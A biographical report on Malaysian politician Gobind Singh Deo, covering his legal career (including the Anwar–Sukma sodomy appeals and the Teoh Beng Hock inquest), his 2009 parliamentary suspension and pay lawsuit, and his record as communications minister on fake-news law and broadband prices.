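# Gobind Singh Deo: from lawyer and MP to Malaysia's Minister of Digital

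## Legal training, law practice and first election, to 2008

Gobind Singh Deo is a Malaysian lawyer and politician who has been Minister of Digital since December 2023, when the government created the post. His ministry is drafting Malaysia's planned law on AI. He is also national chairman of the Democratic Action Party (DAP) and member of Parliament (MP) for Damansara, a suburban seat in Selangor, the state that surrounds Kuala Lumpur.

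### Parliament and the parties

The Dewan Rakyat, the elected lower house of Malaysia's federal Parliament, exists under Article 44 of the constitution, as Sinar Project's *P103 Puchong* notes. Each constituency elects one member, the candidate with the most votes. A government with two-thirds of the seats can amend most of the constitution without other parties' votes. For parties with little prospect of winning power, keeping the government below two-thirds was therefore a goal in itself.

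The Barisan Nasional coalition governed Malaysia without a break until its defeat in May 2018. Its largest member was the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO). The coalition also included a Chinese party, an Indian party and several smaller ones, among them Gerakan, which held Puchong before Gobind did. The DAP, a multiracial centre-left party that draws most of its support from Chinese and Indian Malaysians, was in opposition.

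MPs who are not ministers may practise law, and Gobind continued to do so after his election. In June 2009 he told The Nut Graph, a Malaysian news site, that his firm was "not particularly big" but helped pay for his constituency work while Parliament was withholding his salary during a suspension. He worked as an advocate before and between his two ministerial posts.

### Training and the family firm

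Gobind grew up and went to school in Penang. Press reports of his age are inconsistent. Sinar Project's *Gobind Singh Deo* gives his date of birth as 19 June 1973, which would make him 34 when he entered Parliament in March 2008. *Gobind defined by his famous father* (2008), a profile published in The Star newspaper that April, gave his age as 35, about two months before he would have reached it. A year later, The Nut Graph gave his age as 38, which is inconsistent with both sources. This report uses the 1973 date.

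He studied law at the University of Warwick in Britain and became a barrister of Lincoln's Inn, one of the four London societies that admit barristers. The Star's *YB Tuan Gobind Singh Deo*, a conference biography, dates his admission as an advocate and solicitor of the High Court of Malaya to 1996. In Malaysia that single qualification covers both office work and argument in court. According to SAYS's *9 Badass Facts About Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's First Sikh Federal Minister*, he returned to Malaysia in 1995 and worked at his father's firm, Karpal Singh and Co., until 2006. After ten years there, he opened his own firm, Gobind Singh Deo and Co., in Kuala Lumpur, less than two years before he stood for Parliament.

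Gobind's father, Karpal Singh, had already combined law and politics, the two careers that Gobind took up. In her citation for Karpal's posthumous lifetime award from the Malaysian Bar in 2016, Ambiga Sreenevasan traced both careers to 1970, when he opened his firm and joined the DAP after the race riots of May 1969. Karpal practised criminal, constitutional and administrative law, made his name defending people who faced the death penalty for drug trafficking, and argued more than 600 cases that were published in the law reports. He sat in the Dewan Rakyat for Jelutong, in Penang, from 1978 to 1999 and for Bukit Gelugor from 2004, the year he also became the DAP's national chairman. In 1987 the government detained him without trial under the Internal Security Act.

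Gobind told The Star that the name was "a very useful way of introducing myself" but that people expected much more of him because of it. He put it more bluntly in a March 2009 South China Morning Post article, which Gyani Jarnail Singh reposted in *Father And Son Duo In Malasyian Opposition*: "I am still under his shadow."

### The defence of Sukma Darmawan

The firm's biggest case of those years was the defence of Anwar Ibrahim, and most of Gobind's early public record comes from it. Anwar, now prime minister with Gobind in his cabinet, was deputy prime minister until his dismissal in 1998. Prosecutors then charged him with sodomy, a crime in Malaysia, against Azizan Abu Bakar, his wife's former driver. They tried Anwar together with his adopted brother, Sukma Darmawan, an Indonesian-born businessman accused of abetting the act and of committing the same offence himself. Karpal acted for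 Anwar, while Gobind acted for Sukma. Press reports show Gobind in that role from 2001, after the trial had ended in conviction.

Two features of that trial shaped his later arguments. The date of the alleged offence changed, and Sukma made a confession in custody that he later withdrew. The law report *Public Prosecutor v Dato' Seri Anwar bin Ibrahim & Anor* (2001) records that the charge against Anwar first named May 1994, then May 1992, and finally a night between January and March 1993, and that the charges against Sukma changed in the same way. The High Court judge, Arifin Jaka, held a trial within the trial on whether Sukma had confessed voluntarily, found that he had, and admitted the statement against both men. On 8 August 2000 the judge sentenced Anwar to nine years in prison and Sukma to six, with two strokes of the cane on each of Sukma's two charges.

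Gobind's first success for Sukma was on a secondary charge of perjury. Prosecutors had accused Sukma of lying in an affidavit of August 1998, an offence that carried up to three years in prison. In 2001 they asked the Sessions Court to postpone the case again until the sodomy appeal was over, and Gobind objected. Malaysiakini's *Sukma dismissed of perjury charge, not amounting to acquittal* reported that the judge agreed the court should not wait for an appeal of unknown length and discharged Sukma. The discharge did not amount to an acquittal, so prosecutors could charge him again.

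The main appeal reached the Court of Appeal in early 2003, with Karpal among Anwar's lawyers and Gobind appearing for Sukma beside his elder brother, Jagdeep, according to Malaysiakini. Gobind concentrated on the alibi. Malaysiakini's *Prosecution denied Sukmas fresh alibi, court told* gives his argument in some detail:

- The prosecution changed the date only after Sukma had given notice of where he would say he had been, and then opposed an adjournment for him to prepare a new alibi. Gobind called this bad faith.
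- The new charge spanned about ninety days, which made an alibi almost impossible to assemble.
- The attorney-general of the time had said that he knew Anwar's movements from 1992 to 1998, yet the prosecution gave the defence nothing to help it reconstruct them.
- The judge had in effect required the accused to prove their innocence, when the burden lay on the prosecution.

The trial judge had already answered part of this. He held that the charge was clear enough because it named a place, an hour (about 7.45 in the evening) and a three-month span, and that an exact date was not essential. He rejected the alibi because it began only on 4 February 1993 and did not cover January. That reasoning has some logic, but it also supports Gobind's complaint, since a wider period in a charge makes it more likely that an innocent person's alibi will have a gap.

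When the new attorney-general, Abdul Gani Patail, told the court that nobody had found Anwar's 1993 diary, Gobind overreached by replying that the earlier claim to know Anwar's movements must have been a lie. One of the judges, Pajan Singh Gill, pointed out that records of a minister's movements need not be diaries and told him not to make such assumptions.

The appeal failed on 18 April 2003. In its 206-page written grounds, the court relied on a provision that lets judges dismiss an appeal if no substantial miscarriage of justice has occurred, even if they might decide the points raised in the appellant's favour, according to Malaysiakini's *Court finds no miscarriage of justice in Anwars sodomy trial*.

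That July, Gobind returned to the same three judges to seek bail while Sukma appealed to the Federal Court, Malaysia's highest. He tried to distinguish his client from Anwar, arguing that Sukma had been on bail throughout the trial and the first appeal, had attended every hearing and was no political threat to anyone. He urged the judges not to let Sukma suffer for the efforts to keep Anwar in prison. Pajan told him that this bordered on contempt. "This is my view and I stand by it," Gobind answered, according to Malaysiakini's *Sukmas counsel rapped for contemptuous remark*. The risk was real in this litigation. Human Rights Watch's *Malaysia Anwar Verdict Step Backwards* (2000) had listed one defence lawyer's conviction for contempt over an affidavit, and a sedition charge against Karpal for words he spoke in court. Prosecutors dropped the sedition charge in 2002.

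Gobind challenged Sukma's confession before the Federal Court in May 2004. He said police had handcuffed Sukma in public at the shopping complex where he worked, ransacked his house, held him in a dirty lock-up and questioned him in a humiliating way until he broke down. Malaysiakini's *Police mentally tortured Sukma, court told* reported the two facts Gobind relied on most. A police witness had agreed that officers questioned Sukma for twelve days and were satisfied only on the last day, and the police had admitted stepping in during the confession to add information. Gobind argued that a judge who gave those facts their proper weight would have asked why the confession came so late and concluded that Sukma was telling the police what they wanted to hear.

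He also attacked Arifin's use of the statement. The Star's *Error in using Sukma's confession, court told* (2004) reported his submission that the judge had convicted Sukma of abetment without first making a specific finding on the confession. This looks like the weaker of the two arguments, because the law report records findings that the confession was voluntary and that the relevant part was true. Karpal had made a related point for Anwar in the Court of Appeal, arguing that one accused's confession can support strong evidence against another but cannot be the basis for convicting him (Malaysiakini, *Judge in Anwar trial misdirected himself, says lawyer*). Arifin had held the opposite, though he added that Azizan's testimony was enough without the confession.

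The Federal Court heard final submissions on 20 May 2004, according to *Anwar Ibrahim Sodomy I* (2010), a reposting of the majority judgment. On 2 September it set aside both convictions by two votes to one. Anwar left prison, and Sukma avoided prison and caning. Amnesty International's *Malaysia* (2004) welcomed the ruling as a milestone in restoring confidence in the rule of law, but *Anwar, Sodomy and Freedom* (2005), an article on the Malaysian Bar's website, called it a dangerous fallacy to treat the acquittals as proof that the judiciary had recovered its independence.

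About eight years into practice, Gobind was part of a large defence team, led by his father, that won in Malaysia's highest court in the country's most closely watched prosecution. There is little public record of his other cases before 2008.

### Puchong, March 2008

The DAP's V. David won the Selangor seat of Puchong in 1986 and again, narrowly, in 1990. Boundary changes then abolished the constituency. Later changes restored it for the 2004 election, when Lau Yeng Peng of Gerakan won it for Barisan Nasional.

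*DAP to contest in 47 parliamentary seats and 102 state seats* (Lim, 2008) announced the party's plans on 23 February 2008. Lim Guan Eng, then the DAP's secretary-general, said the aim was to deny Barisan Nasional its two-thirds majority. The platform included cleaner elections, the repeal of laws that violated basic human rights and an independent commission on police misconduct, which suited Gobind, who had spent years attacking a police interrogation. Only four of the 47 federal seats were in Selangor. Neither the party's announcement nor the press coverage makes clear why Gobind was given one of them, but he already held several party positions and his father was national chairman.

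Karpal, who had used a wheelchair since a car accident in 2005, came down from Penang twice to help, although he was defending his own seat. NST's *'Lion of Jelutong' campaigns for cub* (2008) described the two men campaigning together at a night market and food courts, and quoted Karpal describing his son as one of the young opposition politicians expected to replace the older ones. Gobind spoke of winning back David's old seat and said he was confident.

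He won about 61 per cent of the valid vote on 8 March, beating Lau by 35,079 votes to 22,486, a majority of 12,593. The Star printed that majority within weeks of the election. A majority of 19,972 also circulates, but it is wrong because it relies on a total of 15,107 for Lau, which would leave more than 7,000 of that day's ballots unaccounted for.

The comparison with 2004 is instructive.

| Puchong | 2004 | 2008 |
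|---|---|---|
| Registered electors | 59,693 | 75,625 |
| Turnout | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| Lau Yeng Peng (Barisan Nasional) | 21,291 | 22,486 |
| DAP | 9,185 | 35,079 |
| PAS, the Islamic party | 9,409 | no candidate |

Lau gained 1,195 votes in 2008 but still lost heavily to Gobind. The DAP and PAS had split the opposition vote almost evenly in 2004, and PAS stood aside in 2008. That alone would not have been enough for Gobind to win, since the two parties together had trailed Lau by some 2,700 votes. The difference came from changes in the size of the electorate and its turnout. The number of valid votes rose by 17,680, and Gobind polled 16,485 more than the two opposition candidates of 2004 combined. The totals do not show how many of these additional votes came from new voters and how many came from former Lau voters whom he had replaced with others.

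Voters also turned to the opposition well beyond Puchong. Barisan Nasional stayed in power but lost its two-thirds majority, and *The 2008 Malaysian General Elections in Sabah* (Puyok, 2008) relays the view that this was its worst result since 1969. *Ethnic Factor in the 2008 Malaysian General Election* (Puyok, 2008) summarises observers' view that, on the peninsula, Chinese and Indian voters swung to the DAP or Anwar's People's Justice Party, while Malay voters moved from UMNO to the People's Justice Party or PAS. Using electoral, economic and demographic data, Pepinsky (2009) found that neither economic grievances nor generational change appeared to explain the coalition's reduced majority.

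In Selangor, the DAP won all four federal seats it contested, and the three opposition parties together took the state government from Barisan Nasional. They soon formed a coalition, Pakatan Rakyat. Gobind therefore entered the Dewan Rakyat as an opposition member while his party helped govern Selangor, where he held his seat.

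## Opposition MP for Puchong and lawyer, 2008 to 2018

Most of the public record of Gobind's ten years as an opposition MP concerns two disputes that began in 2009. In one, he challenged the Dewan Rakyat's decision to suspend him for a year without pay. In the other, he acted for the family of Teoh Beng Hock, a DAP aide who died after the Malaysian Anti-Corruption Commission (MACC) questioned him. The appeal courts ruled for his side in both disputes in 2014, but neither ruling gave him everything he had asked for.

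### The question to Najib

In October 2006, killers shot Altantuya Shaariibuu, a 28-year-old Mongolian translator, and blew up her body in a forest outside Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors charged two policemen from an elite unit that guarded the deputy prime minister, Najib Razak. They also accused Najib's friend Abdul Razak Baginda, a political analyst who had had an affair with her, of ordering the killing. NBC News' *Malaysia lawmaker barred for murder outburst* reported in March 2009 that a court had acquitted Abdul Razak the previous October and was due to rule on the policemen in April. Najib, then weeks from becoming prime minister, had persistently denied any involvement.

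Gobind knew the case from defending Raja Petra Kamarudin, a blogger on trial for sedition over his April 2008 article "Let's send the Altantuya murderers to hell". On 10 February 2009 he cross-examined Gan Tack Guan, the chief investigating officer in the murder case, who had also lodged the police report against Raja Petra. Gan testified that the police had never taken a statement from Najib.

Reports differ on what else Gan conceded. In *RPK's sedition trial* (2009), a blog's repost of a news report, he agreed that Najib was an "important witness". In *RPK trial* (2009), a report by the national news agency Bernama published on The Nut Graph, he said only that all witnesses are important. Both reports say Najib was not questioned because the police had found he was not involved. Gobind asked how they could know that without a statement from Najib. Two days later, he pressed Gan about a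 photograph and a visa letter mentioned in the article. Gan called the allegations fabricated and said a witness he had approached could not produce the photograph, according to The Nut Graph's *No probes into RPK's "made up stories", court told* (2009).

Gobind raised the matter in the Dewan Rakyat on 12 March, during the committee stage of a supplementary spending bill, with Najib in the chamber. A reader posted an excerpt from Hansard, the official record, under Loh's (2009) interview, *Picking the right battles*. Gobind tells Najib to "Stand up and answer me!", speaks of involvement in a murder case and shouts "Pembunuh!", Malay for "murderer". He also tells the deputy speaker, Ronald Kiandee, who was presiding, "you should be ashamed of yourself". The reader was a critic of Gobind and left gaps between the quoted lines, so the excerpt is better evidence of the words than of the exchange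 around them. NBC News reported the main outburst as "Answer me, you murderer".

Gobind told Loh in June that he had only wanted to know what "important witness" meant. He also said, correctly, that the charge against him concerned the claim that Najib was involved in a murder case, not his choice of words. But he went too far in saying that a witness in the Raja Petra trial had made the same claim. Gan's evidence was a fair basis for asking why the police had not questioned Najib, but it did not support the word "murderer", since Gan had testified that Najib was not involved.

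### Twelve months without pay

On 16 March, Nazri Abdul Aziz, the minister responsible for parliamentary matters, moved to suspend Gobind. The DAP veteran Lim Kit Siang had published the Malay text of the motion three days earlier, in *Gobind to be suspended as MP without pay for one year* (Lim, 2009). The motion accused Gobind of alleging that Najib was involved in a murder case and of insulting the deputy speaker after being ordered to leave the chamber. The penalty was a twelve-month suspension without his pay or benefits as an MP, which Malaysiakini (2009) put at RM157,303.68, or about RM13,100 a month. Fong Po Kuan, another DAP MP, had received a six-month suspension in 2001.

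Opposition members held up the motion for almost an hour. They asked why it had come without the usual seven days' notice and why the Committee of Privileges was not examining the matter first. The Speaker, Pandikar Amin Mulia, replied that the House had greater powers than the committee. He also refused to let Gobind speak. According to The Nut Graph's *Gobind suspended from Parliament for a year* (2009), Pandikar had read Hansard and found breaches of several standing orders, the House's own rules, on offensive language, improper motives, seditious words and comment on a matter before the courts. Karpal Singh asked how the last rule could apply when Najib was not a party to the murder trial. After about forty minutes of debate the opposition walked out, and the motion passed on a voice vote.

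The Nut Graph's *Gobind's one-year suspension fair, says Nazri* (2009) reports the government's case, which Nazri gave to reporters that day. He considered the penalty proportionate because Gobind had made a malicious charge against the deputy prime minister, who was also Barisan Nasional's chief whip. He thought an inquiry was unnecessary because many MPs had witnessed the incident and Hansard had recorded it. He wanted to act at once so that Gobind could not ask, after a second offence, why the first had gone unpunished. Nazri also argued that an MP's immunity was a defence in court and did not limit the House's power over its own members.

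Gobind replied that he had raised the matter with Najib in person to seek clarification, and that the House had then condemned him without hearing him. Anwar Ibrahim, then leader of the opposition, argued that an accuser should be allowed to produce his evidence and be punished only if the allegation proved untrue. Lim (2009) listed the grounds for asking questions: Gan's testimony, court testimony about a photograph of Najib with Altantuya, a private investigator's sworn declaration about their relationship, and the policemen's link to Najib's guard.

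Nazri replied that the House needed no proof, because it was not trying a crime and the issue was the intention behind the remarks. But Gobind could have explained his intention, and Hansard could not establish it, so he had much the better argument about the hearing. His defence was weaker on the insult to the deputy speaker, which the record was enough to prove.

Gobind continued his constituency work in Puchong during the suspension. He told The Nut Graph in June that he visited a market every weekend, met residents over breakfast and toured his three service centres, where constituents brought their problems. Each centre cost about RM2,500 a month. He had spent much of his parliamentary salary on them, and without it he relied on donations, fundraisers and between RM5,000 and RM10,000 a month from his law firm. Volunteers who had received petrol and telephone money now worked without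 it. A new Selangor state fund also offered each MP RM150,000 a year, including RM50,000 for running service centres. He said he had never received the federal constituency allocation that government MPs got.

### The lawsuit over the suspension

Gobind sued the Speaker, the secretary of the House, Nazri and the government on 23 April 2009. Loh (2009) reported in *Gobind to take speaker to court* that a Federal Court ruling against the speaker of the Perak state assembly the week before had encouraged him. Karpal argued the case without a fee.

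He told The Nut Graph that he had three legal objections. First, the motion suspended him "as an MP", although voters had made him one and the House could only keep him out of its sittings. Second, it denied him a hearing. Third, it took away pay that the constitution protects, and in Malaysia, unlike England, the constitution stands above Parliament. He also asked whether an MP who lived on the salary would dare to upset a majority that could remove it by a simple vote. Another DAP member, Chong Chieng Jen, had already tried to get the House to debate the pay. In *Emergency motion on Gobind's suspension* (2009), published four days after the vote, Chong argued that the resolution was illegal because an Act of Parliament gave MPs their benefits.

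The case depended on two articles of the constitution. Article 63(1) bars courts from questioning the validity of proceedings in Parliament. Article 64 requires Parliament to provide for its members' pay by law, which it does through an Act of 1980.

On 22 October 2009, Justice Mohd Ariff Md Yusof held in the High Court that the allegation against Najib was contempt of the House, as The Star (2009) reported, and that he had no jurisdiction over the suspension. The Perak ruling did not help Gobind because that dispute arose from events outside the assembly building, while Gobind had spoken within the "four walls" of Parliament. But the judge agreed with Karpal that Gobind remained an MP with duties to his constituency, and ordered the House to pay him with 8 per cent interest, according to The Nut Graph's *Court dismisses Puchong MP's suspension application* (2009).

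Gobind did not appeal against the part he had lost, so no higher court ruled on whether the House should have heard him before punishing him. The Speaker's side appealed over the money. The Star reported that a Court of Appeal panel led by Justice K.N. Segara upheld the order in March 2012. That October, the Speaker obtained leave to appeal to the Federal Court.

The Federal Court unanimously dismissed that appeal on 3 November 2014, in *Yang Dipertua, Dewan Rakyat & Ors v Gobind Singh Deo*. Justice Suriyadi Halim Omar wrote the judgment for a bench of five, and an opinion article in Malay Mail describes it in detail. The judges accepted that the House defines contempt, that a 1952 Act on parliamentary privileges lets it suspend an offender, and that Article 63(1) protects the passing of a motion as a proceeding. But they held that the House's power to discipline members is not absolute.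 No Act allowed it to withhold pay, which Article 64 guaranteed, and a standing order could not substitute for an Act.

The courts do not interfere in how the House runs its own sittings, but they can intervene when one chamber cancels by resolution something the constitution requires Parliament to provide by law. Suriyadi also argued on policy grounds that a decent income leaves MPs less tempted to use their position to get rich.

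In the ruling, Suriyadi wrote that the House could amend the relevant Act if it wanted the power to withhold pay. But the court had also called it contrary to public policy to deprive an MP of remuneration, and a law that removed all of a suspended member's pay might be challenged under Article 64.

Gobind called any order that takes away an MP's income "most draconian and oppressive" in a DAP statement titled *Parliament has no power to withhold salary and remuneration of MP*. His father, Karpal, had died in a road accident that April. Gobind passed on Karpal's hope that Parliament would review earlier suspensions and repay the members affected too.

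Takiyuddin Hassan, chief whip of the opposition coalition Perikatan Nasional, cited the case in the Dewan Rakyat on 9 December 2024 to argue that the Speaker had acted unconstitutionally in suspending Awang Hashim, the MP for Pendang. The Malaysiakini letter *PN misleading in citing apex court case against Pendang MP suspension*, like the Malay Mail article, argues that the judgment does not support this conclusion. The letter's reading is better, because the power to suspend was no longer in dispute when the case reached the Federal Court, and Gobind won only on pay. At most, Takiyuddin could have cited the finding that the House's disciplinary power has limits.

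Article 63(1) has continued to protect the Speaker. In 2025 the Court of Appeal relied on it to reject a challenge by Bersatu, a Perikatan Nasional party, over four MPs who had left the party. The Vibes' *Federal Court denies Bersatu's bid to challenge Sabah parliamentary seat rulings* (2026) reported that the Federal Court refused Bersatu leave to appeal by two votes to one.

### The death of Teoh Beng Hock

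Teoh Beng Hock, aged 30, was political secretary to Ean Yong Hian Wah, a DAP member of Selangor's state cabinet. On 15 July 2009 the MACC called him to its office on the 14th floor of Plaza Masalam in Shah Alam as a witness in an investigation into alleged misuse of state funds. He was found dead the next day on a fifth-floor landing of the same building. Gobind, four months into his suspension, represented the family at the inquest.

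He concentrated on what the pathologists knew and who had told them. In August 2009 he cross-examined Khairul Azman Ibrahim, a consultant at a government hospital, who had rejected homicide. Khairul had not spoken to the MACC officers. The police investigator had told him that questioning ended at about 3.30 in the morning, that Teoh was free to go but slept on a sofa, and that someone saw him walking around the office between 5 and 5.30. Gobind suggested that Khairul had no evidence of homicide because he had not looked for any. "It's not my duty to interrogate the police," Khairul replied, according to The Nut Graph's *Teoh's death* (2009). The coroner later placed the death between 11.15 a.m. and 1.15 p.m., more than five hours after the last sighting Khairul had been told about.

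The sharper clash came after a second post-mortem. Pornthip Rojanasunand, a Thai pathologist engaged by the Selangor government, thought someone might have dragged Teoh and thrown him out of the window. Peter Vanezis, a British pathologist engaged by the MACC, thought it unlikely that anyone had forced Teoh out while he was conscious, but could not be certain. Malaysiakini's *Counsel, pathologist thrust, parry over report* reported that Gobind called Vanezis arrogant and Vanezis asked why Gobind was harassing him.

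Gobind nevertheless won useful admissions from Vanezis, who said the MACC had briefed him on the facts, agreed that an expert needed the full picture before writing a report, and said shoe marks on the office wall were outside his field. These admissions did not prove homicide, but they weakened the case for ruling it out. Pornthip's evidence also came from an interested party, since the DAP helped run the state government that had engaged her.

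The Teoh Beng Hock Association for Democratic Advancement, which campaigns with the family, has accused the MACC's lawyer of pressing for a suicide verdict. It has also accused the Attorney-General's Chambers of holding back a note for a year and producing it only when the inquest was nearly over.

The coroner, Azmil Muntapha Abas, returned an open verdict on 5 January 2011. He would not find suicide on "guesswork", and he also ruled out homicide. He accepted that Teoh had a neck injury from before the fall but found no evidence that it had contributed to the death. In Malaysiakini's *Coroner finds force used on Teoh*, Gobind argued that this left the main question unanswered, because Teoh had no such injuries when he entered the MACC office and he never left the building.

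A royal commission led by Federal Court judge James Foong then took evidence. The Sun reported one MACC officer's testimony that it was common to take statements until 2 a.m., at the witness's "convenience". The commission concluded in July 2011 that aggressive questioning by MACC officers had driven Teoh to suicide.

Gobind continued to challenge the inquest verdict on behalf of Teoh's brother, Meng Kee. The High Court refused to revise it in December 2011, but in February 2013 the Court of Appeal gave permission for a further appeal. His main argument in the Court of Appeal concerned the standard of proof. The coroner had cited an earlier inquest in which the standard could range from the civil test, the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), to the criminal test of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Gobind argued in The Star's *Lawyer* (2014) that the coroner had then applied the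 criminal test without explaining why.

Gobind argued that the civil test should apply throughout, because an inquest has no accused and cannot convict or sentence anyone. In Malaysiakini's *Gobind*, he also argued that a magistrate had the power to find murder or culpable homicide and a duty to reach a conclusion. He asked the court to substitute a verdict of homicide.

The Court of Appeal set aside the open verdict on 5 September 2014. Mohamad Ariff, the judge who had restored Gobind's pay five years earlier, presided. In *Teoh Meng Kee v Public Prosecutor* (2014), the three judges gave separate judgments but all adopted the civil standard of proof. They found that Teoh died from injuries in a fall that resulted from, or was accelerated by, the unlawful acts of persons unknown, including the MACC officers involved in his arrest and investigation.

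Justice Mah Weng Kwai thought the window was too high for Teoh to have climbed out, noted that nobody had confirmed Teoh had written the alleged suicide note, and suggested that a stranglehold might explain the neck injury. Justice Hamid Sultan Abu Backer said the law did not allow open verdicts. Malaysiakini's *Court overturns open verdict on Beng Hock* suggests that Mohamad Ariff disagreed with him on that point.

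Gobind called it a landmark decision that should govern all future inquests and might require a second look at past ones. The court fully accepted his position on the standard of proof. On the cause of death he got most of what he wanted, but the court did not use the word homicide or name a culprit. The lower standard made the finding possible but limited its use, because prosecutors would still have to prove any criminal charge beyond reasonable doubt.

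They never brought one. After a further police investigation, the Attorney-General's Chambers announced in May 2025 that there was too little evidence that anyone had committed an offence, according to The Star's *No further action on Teoh Beng Hock's death, says AG's Chambers* (2025). The Attorney-General told the family's lawyer that the evidence could not meet the criminal standard of proof. The family and two civil society groups rejected that explanation in *It's Not Lack of Evidence, But Lack of Action* (2025).

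Gobind, by then a cabinet minister, joined the DAP's secretary-general, Anthony Loke, in asking the Attorney-General to reconsider. Their statement, reported in The Vibes' *DAP urges Attorney-General to review NFA decision in Teoh Beng Hock case* (2025), relied partly on the findings Gobind had helped to win in 2014. MACC head Azam Baki apologised to the family on 16 July 2025, the sixteenth anniversary of the death (Malay Mail, 2025). In February 2026 the Home Ministry told the Dewan Rakyat that the case was still closed (Malay Mail, 2026).

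### Confrontation and re-election in 2013

In November 2010, eight months after Gobind's suspension ended, Pandikar ejected him from the House again for arguing, The Star (2010) reported. Karpal had just asked the home minister why police had blocked the convoy of a former sultan of Kelantan.

In 2009, Loh had asked Gobind whether he should pick his battles, since shouting matches usually ended with opposition MPs outside the chamber and let Barisan Nasional accuse them of causing trouble. After a long pause, Gobind attributed his conduct to being straightforward. He said an MP had a duty to ask hard and sensitive questions, and that the Altantuya case was on many people's minds in Malaysia and abroad. He had no regrets. He also said he would not repeat his words about Najib outside Parliament, because Najib had never challenged him to. This was prudent for a lawyer, since parliamentary immunity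 would not have covered him there, but it left him open to Pandikar's charge that he was hiding behind that immunity.

Puchong's voters re-elected him in the May 2013 general election with a majority of 32,802 votes, more than two and a half times his majority in 2008. Barisan Nasional kept power, and he stayed in opposition for another five years.

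## Communications minister, then lawyer and backbencher again, 2018 to 2023

Gobind's time in opposition ended with the general election of 9 May 2018, when Pakatan Harapan, the DAP's coalition since 2015, defeated Barisan Nasional. He won Puchong for a third time, with a majority of 47,635. He received slightly fewer votes than in 2013 (60,429, down from 62,938), but the vote against him fell by about 7,000 and was split between Gerakan and PAS.

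The new prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, made Gobind Minister of Communications and Multimedia on 21 May. Mahathir had also been prime minister when the government detained Karpal in 1987 and when prosecutors charged Anwar and Sukma. Asia Samachar's *Historic moment. Gobind becomes first Sikh minister in Asia outside India* (2018) noted that Gobind was Malaysia's first Sikh minister.

Gobind held the post for 21 months. His clearest success was cheaper and faster broadband. He achieved much less on the laws that restrict speech, although he had named media freedom as his priority.

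### The Anti-Fake News Act and section 233

Najib's government introduced the Anti-Fake News Act on 26 March 2018, and it came into force on 11 April, four weeks before the election. It made creating or spreading false news a crime punishable by up to six years in prison. The first conviction came that month, according to Conventus Law (2019). Little India reported that Gobind, on taking office, said the government would amend or abolish the Act. A day later he promised to repeal it.

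The Dewan Rakyat passed a bill to repeal the Anti-Fake News Act on 16 August 2018. The Senate rejected it on 12 September by 28 votes to 21, with three abstentions, according to Bernama's *Senate rejects Anti-fake News (abolition) Bill 2018* (2018). Senators appointed under the previous government dominated the upper house. According to PCIJ's *Malaysia no class act* (2019), this was apparently the first bill the Senate had ever blocked.

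Khairul Azwan Harun, the UMNO senator who called for the recorded vote, conceded that the law was "very unpopular" but thought Parliament could improve it. He told Malay Mail that targeted misinformation had compromised elections in the United States and that false news had targeted Mahathir that same week. This was a fair argument for having some law on disinformation, but not for keeping the existing Act in force in the meantime.

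The constitution allows the Senate to delay a bill of this kind for about a year, but the Senate cannot stop it if the Dewan Rakyat passes it again. The government waited and then reintroduced the repeal. The Dewan Rakyat approved it on 9 October 2019 by 93 votes to 53, Malay Mail reported. Mohamad Ariff, the former judge who had restored Gobind's pay ten years earlier, presided as Speaker. The Senate passed the repeal on 19 December, according to Bernama's *Dewan Negara passes repeal of Anti-Fake News Act* (2019).

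Gobind had announced the policy, but others took it through Parliament. The law minister, Liew Vui Keong, reintroduced the bill, and Liew's deputy, Mohamed Hanipa Maidin, closed the Senate debate both times.

On the day of the first Dewan Rakyat vote, Matthew Bugher of ARTICLE 19, a freedom-of-expression organisation, called the repeal "an easy win" and an important first step. The organisation also asked for reform of the other laws that earlier governments had used to suppress dissent.

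One of those laws, Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, was in Gobind's own portfolio. It made posting false, menacing or "offensive" content with intent to annoy a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. A year into the new government, PCIJ reported that the investigation of the human-rights activist Fadiah Nadwa Fikri had drawn wide coverage. The public often learned of cases against lesser-known Malaysians only after their convictions, it said, and people without access to a lawyer fared worst.

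Section 233 was still unchanged when Gobind left office, the largest omission in the record of a minister who put media freedom first. The Senate is a partial excuse, since it could have delayed an amendment as it delayed the repeal. But his ministry administered this Act, so he could have introduced an amendment himself.

The Pakatan Harapan government also fell before it could set up the media council it had promised, through which the press would regulate itself in place of government control. A committee of media representatives had begun drafting the plan only weeks earlier, in January 2020, and Parliament did not pass a Media Council Act until 2025.

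### Broadband prices

Gobind had promised to work towards doubling internet speeds and halving the price, as Wong (2018) recalled in *Malaysians can expect cheaper broadband by end of this year*. He used the Mandatory Standard on Access Pricing, which capped wholesale prices. Telekom Malaysia dominated the fixed network, and rivals had to pay to reach customers over its lines. High access prices limited how far those rivals could lower what they charged households. The cap let them undercut Telekom Malaysia, which then had to respond.

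The cap predated Gobind's appointment. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the industry regulator, had spent 2017 reviewing the standard, and the new prices were due on 1 January 2018. Telekom Malaysia asked the regulator to reconsider some of them, and the matter then awaited the minister's decision, according to The Malaysian Insight (2018). Gobind decided that the prices must apply. Enforcement began on 8 June, less than three weeks after he took office, and on 20 June he said retail prices could fall by as much as 25 per cent by the end of the year.

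Malaysiakini's *Consumers to enjoy cheaper fixed broadband prices* reported an MCMC statement that Telekom Malaysia, Maxis, TIME and Celcom were cutting the prices of fixed broadband packages by up to 56 per cent. Early in 2019, Gobind said the ministry had met its 25 per cent target and that three of the companies had cut prices by between 30 and 65 per cent, The Malaysian Insight reported.

Those figures include the companies' deepest cuts. The averages in the World Bank's *Malaysia’s need for speed* are a better measure:

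- The average price of a 30 Mbps plan, a basic service by international standards, fell by over 30 per cent in 2018. For plans above 1 Gbps the fall was 40 per cent.
- Subscriptions faster than 100 Mbps rose eightfold, to 1.2 million, by the end of 2018.
- Average fixed broadband speeds trebled within a year.
- In December 2017 the five fastest countries had average speeds more than six times Malaysia's. By March 2019 the ratio was just over two.

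Gobind therefore exceeded his promise on speed but fell short of it on price. The World Bank simply compared the market before and after the cap, so its comparison cannot separate the cap's effect from that of other changes in the market. But the cap is the most likely cause, because the new plans appeared within three months, prices fell for every type of plan, and a single company had until then held 90 per cent of the market. The regulator deserves much of the credit for designing the cap. Gobind's contribution was to end a five-month delay that the previous minister had left unresolved.

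### Fibre, 5G and digital television

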